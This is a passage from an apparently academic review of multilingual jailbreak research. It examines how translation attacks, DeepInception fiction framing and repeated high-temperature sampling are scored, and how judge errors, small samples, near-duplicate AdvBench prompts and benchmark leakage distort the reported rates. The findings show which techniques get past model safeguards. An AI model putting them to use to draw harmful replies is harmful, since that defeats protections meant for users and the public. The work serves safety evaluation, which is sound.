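| Llama 2 7B | Four languages | 46 | 25 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vicuna 7B | Four languages | 50 | 40 | 3 |
| Vicuna 7B | English | 15 | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | Four languages | 48 | 29 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | English | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of 150 | Four languages | 144 | 94 | 4 |
| Total of 150 | English | 19 | 2 | 12 |

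Translation ranked first among the eight attacks when scored by the keyword list or the classifier, and last when scored by the StrongREJECT-style judge. Under that judge, it did worse than no attack. Plain English requests got 12 useful answers and translated ones got 4, even with four attempts each. The difference comes entirely from Vicuna, which had so little safety training that translation had little to bypass and could leave the model unable to understand the request. Deng and colleagues found a similar drop for Vicuna from English to Bengali in 2023.

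Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 Vicuna replies that the scoring model had chosen for the classifier. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those 40 were translations. This is stronger evidence against the classifier than its disagreement with the other judges, because a translation gives an attacker nothing new.

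The classifier is not always the more lenient of the two. On DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in layers of science fiction, it counted no successes, while the StrongREJECT-style judge counted 56 out of 150. The two may score fiction differently, or one may be making errors. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell which because they had no independent labels for individual replies.

The figure of 4 out of 150 is uncertain for the same reason. Souly and colleagues' validation used GPT-4o mini, and its results may not apply to Qwen3-30B. The figure also depends on the threshold. A score above 0.5 requires the two ratings to add up to at least 7 out of 10, so a reply that is middling on both counts as a failure. A lower threshold would give a higher rate, though it shouldn't turn the 31 translated requests into successes.

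All three models are also small. GPT-4 probably understood Zulu and Scots Gaelic much better than Vicuna did, so the drop from 144 to 4 doesn't show that Yong and colleagues' 79% would fall as sharply.

### The 2023 labels under a looser rule

Souly and colleagues somewhat unfairly include Yong and colleagues among the studies that count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success. Yong and colleagues used human annotators and put unclear replies in a separate category, which they didn't count as successful. They would have put all 31 of the Vicuna translations in that category. Their abstract describes the successes as replies with "actionable items" that help users towards their harmful goals.

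Their published table has enough data to calculate the success rate if every reply that wasn't a refusal had counted as a success. In the table below, the second column is their success rate, and the third adds the invalid replies to it.

| Language | Success, as published | Any reply that isn't a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Hmong | 28.9% | 95.4% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 82.9% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 81.7% |
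| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 54.8% |
| English | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The looser rule more than triples the Hmong rate and moves Hmong from third to first among the four languages. The English rate doesn't change, because GPT-4 gave no invalid replies in English. A judge that only checks for refusals therefore inflates both the low-resource rates and their gap with English, especially in languages where the model's comprehension is weakest.

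The combined rate for the four languages can't be lower than the rate for Hmong alone, so it would have been at least 95.4%. That is close to the 96.0% that Nguyen and colleagues found with a keyword list on much weaker models. A rule this permissive can hardly show a difference between models.

Yong and colleagues avoid this problem by using human labels, but they don't avoid the one that Souly and colleagues found in Scots Gaelic. They count a reply as a success if it contains even one action that helps towards the harmful aim, and a vague reply can contain one. Their 79% is best read as the share of requests to which GPT-4 gave a relevant, willing answer in at least one of four languages, not as an estimate of how often an attacker would have got working instructions.

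### Refusal or usefulness

The argument for scoring usefulness is that attackers want answers they can use. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions and gets a translation of the question, or advice to plan carefully, is no better off than if the model had refused. A study that counts these replies as successful attacks overstates the danger. It may also lead researchers to focus on the wrong attacks, as the reversed rankings from the keyword list suggest.

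Counting refusals makes more sense for studying safety training, as Wei and colleagues were doing in *Jailbroken*. A vague answer in Scots Gaelic is evidence that GPT-4's safety training didn't reliably cover that request in that language. If a developer improves the model's Gaelic without changing its safety training, the vague answer may become a useful one. A usefulness score would not reveal this risk, because it would be low due to the model's weak Gaelic, which further training was likely to improve.

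This matters for comparisons over time. Let v be the share of replies that are valid and s the share of valid replies that are successes, as before, and let q be the average usefulness of the successful replies on a scale from 0 to 1. If all other replies score 0, the average usefulness score is

average score = v × s × q.

GPT-4's success rate in Zulu was 53% in 2023. Suppose those answers had an average usefulness of 0.2, and that a newer model answers only 15% of the same requests but with an average usefulness of 0.8. The last three figures are invented. The average score would rise slightly, from 0.11 to 0.12, while the success rate fell by more than two thirds. One researcher could correctly report that safety training now works far better in Zulu, and another could correctly report that the danger from Zulu requests has barely changed.

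Usefulness scores can also be too low because most judges read the reply in English, and an error in back-translation can make a coherent reply look confused. The effect should be largest in the languages that Google Translate handles worst. A Hmong speaker who reads the original reply might find it more helpful than the judge did. Usefulness is also a less suitable measure for requests such as those for hateful text, which can do harm without helping anyone carry out a plan.

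A study can report both measures, since neither can replace the other. If it publishes the shares of refusals, invalid replies and successes, along with a graded score for the successes, readers can calculate whichever rate they need. The Hmong recalculation was possible only because Yong and colleagues published results in all three categories for every language. Nguyen and colleagues recommend stating the definition of success and the score threshold, and reporting compliance separately from the severity of the harm.

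### Model judges and native speakers

Most of the re-tests rely on model judges, so their results depend on whether those judges can grade replies to requests in low-resource languages. The available checks gave mixed results. Two found close agreement with humans: Deng and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.86 between GPT-4 and human labels in 2023, and Zhang and colleagues report kappas of 0.80 to 0.83 between model judges and native speakers. In *TukaBench*, however, GPT-4.1 matched native speakers on only 65.1% of replies.

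The figures can't be compared directly, because kappa corrects for chance agreement and a plain percentage does not. When nearly all replies are refusals, a judge can agree with people 95% of the time and still have a kappa of about 0.5. But correcting for chance would make the *TukaBench* result look worse, since some of its 65.1% agreement would have occurred by chance. The most likely explanations for the difference are that GPT-4.1 is weaker in Yoruba or Igbo than newer judges are in MultiJail's languages, and that the *TukaBench* replies were harder to classify.

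*RTP-LX* (2024), a study of toxic language, gives some reason to expect scoring problems outside the larger languages. It compared ten language models with human judges on a multilingual set of texts. The models' accuracy was usually acceptable, but they agreed poorly with people on how toxic a text was overall, especially when the harm was subtle or depended on context. They wrongly flagged between about 0% and 40% of harmless texts, depending on the model. These models are now old, and judging toxicity is a different task from judging whether a reply fulfils a request.

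Even a fairly accurate judge can mislead when success is rare. If t is the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of other replies that it wrongly counts as successes, then

measured rate = h × t + f × (1 − t).

If a judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones, a true success rate of 50% would be measured as 47.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. A true rate of 3% would be measured as 7.6%, and most of the counted successes would be false positives. A fall in the true rate from 3% to 1% would appear as a fall from 7.6% to 5.9%. Such errors hardly affect the conclusion that Llama 3.1 8B is weak in Bengali, but they could easily hide the differences between the safest closed models.

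A judge's errors can also create a false gap between languages. Suppose a model gives harmful replies 3% of the time in both English and language X. The judge catches 90% of these in each language, but also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless replies in English and 8% in X. It would report rates of 4.6% for English and 10.5% for X, although the model is equally safe in both. In 2023, Wang and colleagues' GPT-3.5 judge was too severe on Hindi replies but about right on English ones.

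A single agreement figure for all languages can hide such a difference. To correct for the difference, a study would need native speakers to label a sample of replies in each language, including enough replies the judge marked safe to estimate how many successes it missed. If a model's true success rate is 2%, a random sample of 100 replies would contain only about two successes, so the sample would have to be much larger than is practical for most of these studies.

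## Repeated attempts, small samples and flawed prompts

Even with a perfect judge, a success rate depends on how often the tester tries each request, how many requests there are, and whether the requests are really harmful. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful English requests to Llama 2 7B once each, it answered none. When they sent each request 100 times, it answered about half at least once. Sample size is also a problem for the re-tests. Even MultiJail's 315 prompts are too few to show reliably that an 8% success rate in one language has halved.

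### Asking more than once

Counting a request as a success if any of K independent replies is harmful raises the success rate, as combining languages did in 2023. If each reply has a chance p of being harmful, the rate becomes 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance becomes about 60% over 90 tries. This rate is the share of requests that succeed at least once, which can be far higher than the share of harmful replies. For this reason, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the term "attack success rate" misleading.

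The table shows what each test's counting rule would report if every reply had a 1% chance of being harmful.

| Test | Replies per request | What counts | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, one language | 1 | that reply | 1% |
| Marx and Dunaiski, single-turn | 1 | that reply | 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 per setting | the average | 1% |
| Broomfield and colleagues | 3 | any success | 3% |
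| Yong and colleagues, four languages combined | 4 | any success | 4% |
| Deng and colleagues, nine languages combined | 9 | any success | 9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, repeated English requests | 100 | any success | 63% |

In the last of these tests, Nguyen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The keyword list counted a success for all 50 requests, the classifier for 80% and the StrongREJECT-style judge for 50%. One of the researchers read the replies and, using an informal standard, put the figure at about 42%. Some replies were incoherent text containing words from the request.

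With so many tries, a judge that wrongly flagged only 0.7% of replies would report a rate of about 50% for a model that never gave a harmful answer. The manual reading makes it unlikely that such errors explain the whole result, but one person's informal judgment is weak confirmation.

These results also suggest a fairer baseline for translation, which is asking four times in English. If all the requests were equally easy, a 50% success rate after 100 tries would mean that each reply had about a 0.7% chance of success. Four tries in English would then succeed on 2.7% of the requests, or one or two of the 50, and on more if some requests were easier than others. The four-language attack succeeded on one of the same 50 requests under the StrongREJECT-style judge. Translation therefore had no visible advantage over the English baseline on this model, though the numbers are tiny and Llama 2 7B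 reads those languages poorly.

### Unequal requests and temperature

The formula overstates the effect of repetition when some requests are much easier than others. Suppose a model gives harmful replies 2% of the time across a set of 100 requests. If every request has a 2% chance, about 64 of them will succeed at least once in 50 tries. If two requests always succeed and the rest never do, only those two will succeed in 50 tries. A test with one reply per request can't distinguish these cases.

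Real requests fall somewhere between these two cases. In another of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the science-fiction attack DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests to Vicuna with one reply per request and on 66% with five. If every request had the same 32% chance of success on each independent try, five tries would have succeeded on 85% of requests.

Temperature matters mainly when requests are tried repeatedly. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two sizes of Llama 2 under 49 combinations of sampling settings and collected 49 replies to each request under each combination. The success rate for a single try stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests went from having almost no chance of success to having a small chance.

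They were checking a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which reported an 89% success rate for varying the sampling settings and 31% for a rival attack. The first figure was based on the best of 392 replies per request, while the second was based on only one. In a further test, they sent 160 unaltered requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. This worked on 83% of the requests with Llama 2 7B, close to the 88% that other researchers reported for the best of 17 jailbreaks, though the two results came from different judges.

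Temperature should have little effect on a plain translation attack with one reply per request. In Deng and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5's rate of unsafe replies to Swahili prompts was 7.94% at temperature 0 and averaged 8.15% over three runs with random sampling.

### Consistency in low-resource languages

Zhang and colleagues collected ten replies per prompt at each of their four sampling settings. They chose that number after a simulation in which one underlying trait determined how safe each model was. In the simulated data, the main pattern accounted for only 24% of the variation with one reply per prompt, 73% with ten, and more than 85% with thirty.

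A model's average rate barely changed between settings, but the prompts it failed on changed more. The median kappa for agreement between settings of the same model was only 0.59.

Replies were also less consistent in low-resource languages. Javanese, Bengali and Swahili had more prompts that got a safe reply on some tries and an unsafe one on others, while English had the fewest. English also had the highest rate of harmful replies when Zhang and colleagues pooled the results from all their models, so a lower rate can't explain its consistency.

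A single-try comparison can miss a difference between languages that could matter to a persistent attacker. Suppose a model gives harmful replies 5% of the time in both English and Javanese. If the same 5% of prompts always succeed in English, ten tries are no better than one. If every prompt in Javanese has a 5% chance on each try, ten tries would succeed at least once on about 40% of prompts. Zhang and colleagues report only average rates, but they have released their data, so someone could calculate the rates for ten tries.

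Some of the apparent inconsistency in a model's replies may come from judges giving similar replies different grades. On a sample of replies, three model judges agreed less in Javanese (a kappa of 0.66) and Bengali (0.68) than in English (0.78).

### What 46 replies can show

DeepSeek-V3's high rates in Marx and Dunaiski's test apparently come from only 46 replies in each language. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for these and other results, calculated with Wilson's method, which works well when there are few successes. If researchers repeated a test many times with new prompts of the same kind, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

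| Test | Harmful replies | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, Swahili, Marx and Dunaiski | 6 of 46 | 13.0% | 6% to 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Zulu, Marx and Dunaiski | 8 of 46 | 17.4% | 9% to 31% |
| GPT-3.5, Swahili, Deng and colleagues | 25 of 315 | 7.9% | 5% to 11% |
| GPT-4, Swahili, Deng and colleagues | 20 of 315 | 6.3% | 4% to 10% |
| GPT-4, Zulu, Yong and colleagues | 276 of 520 | 53.1% | 49% to 57% |
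| Claude Haiku 4.5, Yoruba, *TukaBench* | 58 of 100 | 58% | 48% to 67% |
| GPT-5.2, Swahili, *TukaBench* | 0 of 100 | 0% | 0% to 4% |

DeepSeek-V3's Swahili rate is 5 points higher than GPT-3.5's was in 2023, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +18 points, so DeepSeek-V3 could be slightly safer than GPT-3.5 was or much less safe. The interval accounts only for chance variation, and the tests also differed in translations, judge and choice of prompts.

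DeepSeek's figures also stand out partly because they are the highest of 28 results, from seven models in four languages. If every model had a true rate of 6% in every language, close to GPT-4's Swahili rate in 2023, and the results were independent, there would still be about an 80% chance that at least one result reached 13%, and about a 15% chance that one reached 17.4%. Chance is a less convincing explanation for two high rates on the same model.

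Small samples are good enough when the effect is large. Even the lower end of the interval for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Yoruba is far above its 2% rate in English. Small samples are much less useful for measuring a further fall in a rate that was already low. A study would need about 550 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 8% to 4%. With MultiJail's 315 prompts, the chance is a little over half. Researchers could use fewer than 550 if they sent both models the same prompts and compared the results prompt by prompt, but they would need the older model's result for each prompt.

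Collecting more replies to the same prompts has limited value, because extra replies add no information if a model always treats a prompt the same way. Dividing a small set of prompts into topics makes the results even less precise. *SomaliBench Eval* splits its 100 prompts into seven categories of 10 to 20, so a single reply changes a category's rate by 5 to 10 points. A model that gives no harmful replies in a category of ten could still have a true rate as high as 28%.

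### Near-duplicates in AdvBench

A language model wrote AdvBench's 520 prompts, and many are very similar. Souly and colleagues found that 24 ask for bomb-making instructions. They also criticize prompts that make little sense, including one that seems to treat eco-terrorism as terrorism against the environment.

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, compared every AdvBench prompt with every other on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. More than 45% of the prompts had a near-identical match (0.95 or above), and more than 11% had an almost exact copy (0.99 or above). At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% had no match, compared with nearly 94% of a same-sized sample from a set of school mathematics problems.

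*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) reports less extreme duplication in AdvBench. The paper combined AdvBench with other prompt sets and removed near-duplicates at the same 0.85 threshold, which left 360 of the 520 AdvBench prompts. Golchin and Wetter count both prompts in a similar pair as duplicates, whereas removing duplicates leaves one of them. The two teams may also have measured similarity differently.

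The repetition makes AdvBench results less precise than results from 520 independent prompts would be. If the set were only as informative as 360 independent prompts, the margin of error for GPT-4's 53% rate in Zulu would grow from about 4 points to 5. Repetition also gives some topics too much weight. Replacing the 24 bomb prompts with a single one would put the Zulu rate at 50.9% if all 24 had succeeded and 55.5% if none had. Neither change would overturn the main 2023 finding. A translation error could have a larger effect, because the same mistranslated phrase may appear in many similar prompts.

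### Harmless questions in MultiJail

In a check by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 rated 45 MultiJail prompts, 14% of the set, as harmless or open to a harmless reading. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details.

Deng and colleagues took most of their prompts from harmful conversations in Anthropic's collection but kept only the first sentence of each, so a prompt can lose the context that made it harmful. Souly and colleagues objected to the collection because it contains whole conversations and nobody had filtered out vague or unanswerable requests.

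Harmless prompts can raise the success rate if a judge counts ordinary answers to them as unsafe, making a helpful model look dangerous, or lower it if the judge counts those answers as safe. In 2023, GPT-4 gave only three unsafe replies in English, so the harmless prompts probably lowered the rates in that test more than they raised them. If all 25 of GPT-3.5's unsafe Swahili replies were to the other 270 prompts, its rate on those was 9.3%, compared with 7.9% on the full set.

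Comparisons between languages are probably more reliable, since the questions are the same in every language. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the harmlessness ratings and the extra difficulty of individual prompts in translation. But the ratings came from one model, and nobody has published MultiJail rates without the 45 prompts.

Other prompt sets have worse problems. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests used in the comparison of 17 jailbreaks. Even in unaltered English, these requests had succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. Some were ordinary questions, such as one about how to use adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, only one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy prohibited.

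### Prompts in the training data

Low rates on AdvBench or MultiJail could partly reflect training on these public prompts. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports such leakage with other tests. Across 20 benchmarks, some base models (models before instruction and safety training) could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked examples substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. Recalling an answer helps on a knowledge test, but seeing a harmful request on a web page doesn't teach a model to refuse it, so the greater risk for jailbreak tests is that the prompts enter safety training.

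Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found a possible sign of this in guardrail models, which are separate classifiers that screen requests. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy was 91.0% on public prompts and 33.8% on 145 new ones. Young suggests that training on public prompts may be responsible. But many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as business or research tasks, so they may have been harder. Another guardrail model's accuracy was only 6.5 percentage points lower on the new prompts.

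Neither study shows that a chat model trained on AdvBench or MultiJail, but the publication dates allow a partial check on the 2023 baselines. Anthropic had published the source of most MultiJail prompts in 2022, so GPT-4's training data could have included the English versions, which would have exaggerated the gap between English and other languages. AdvBench came out in July 2023, a month after the version of GPT-4 that both teams tested. GPT-4's English rate was 0.95% on MultiJail and 0.96% on AdvBench, so leakage isn't needed to explain the low MultiJail rate.

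The best test for later models would be to write new prompts that match MultiJail's in topic, wording and difficulty, and have the same translators translate both sets. A much lower rate of unsafe answers on the old prompts would suggest that they had leaked into the training data.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together are enough for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. Their example is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, which would be unfair however large the sample. The second, measurement validity, is that each test measures its quantity accurately, with prompts that are actually harmful and a judge that applies the intended definition of success.

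A comparison does not meet the first condition if it sets a later rate for plain translation into one language against either the 83.49% for Swahili with AIM or the 79% for four languages combined.

DeepSeek's 13.0% and GPT-3.5's 7.94% are more comparable, since both are single-try rates for plain translation into Swahili. However, the prompts and judges differed. Even using the same judge would not guarantee a fair comparison, because its error rates may differ between models.

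Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't correct such problems afterwards without detailed records of the original experiment. Researchers could test the effect of a new scoring rule using only saved replies from 2023. But if they had saved one reply per prompt, they would need access to the old models to find out how often the model would have failed in ten tries.

Outsiders can run gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 and gpt-4-0613 only while OpenAI offers them. The open-weight part of the 2023 study is easier to repeat, because Deng and colleagues name the exact versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and SeaLLM-v2 they used, and anyone with the weights can run those models on the published MultiJail prompts. Scoring the outputs with a new judge would give a true 2023 baseline for that judge, though only for small models.

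The judge may also change or disappear. Souly and colleagues note that results from a judge on a company's servers, such as GPT-4, may not be reproducible if the company alters it. Marx and Dunaiski warn that developers keep updating the models they tested, so the newer results face the same problem. Future researchers can regrade today's replies only if the original teams keep them, along with the exact prompts, model versions and sampling settings.
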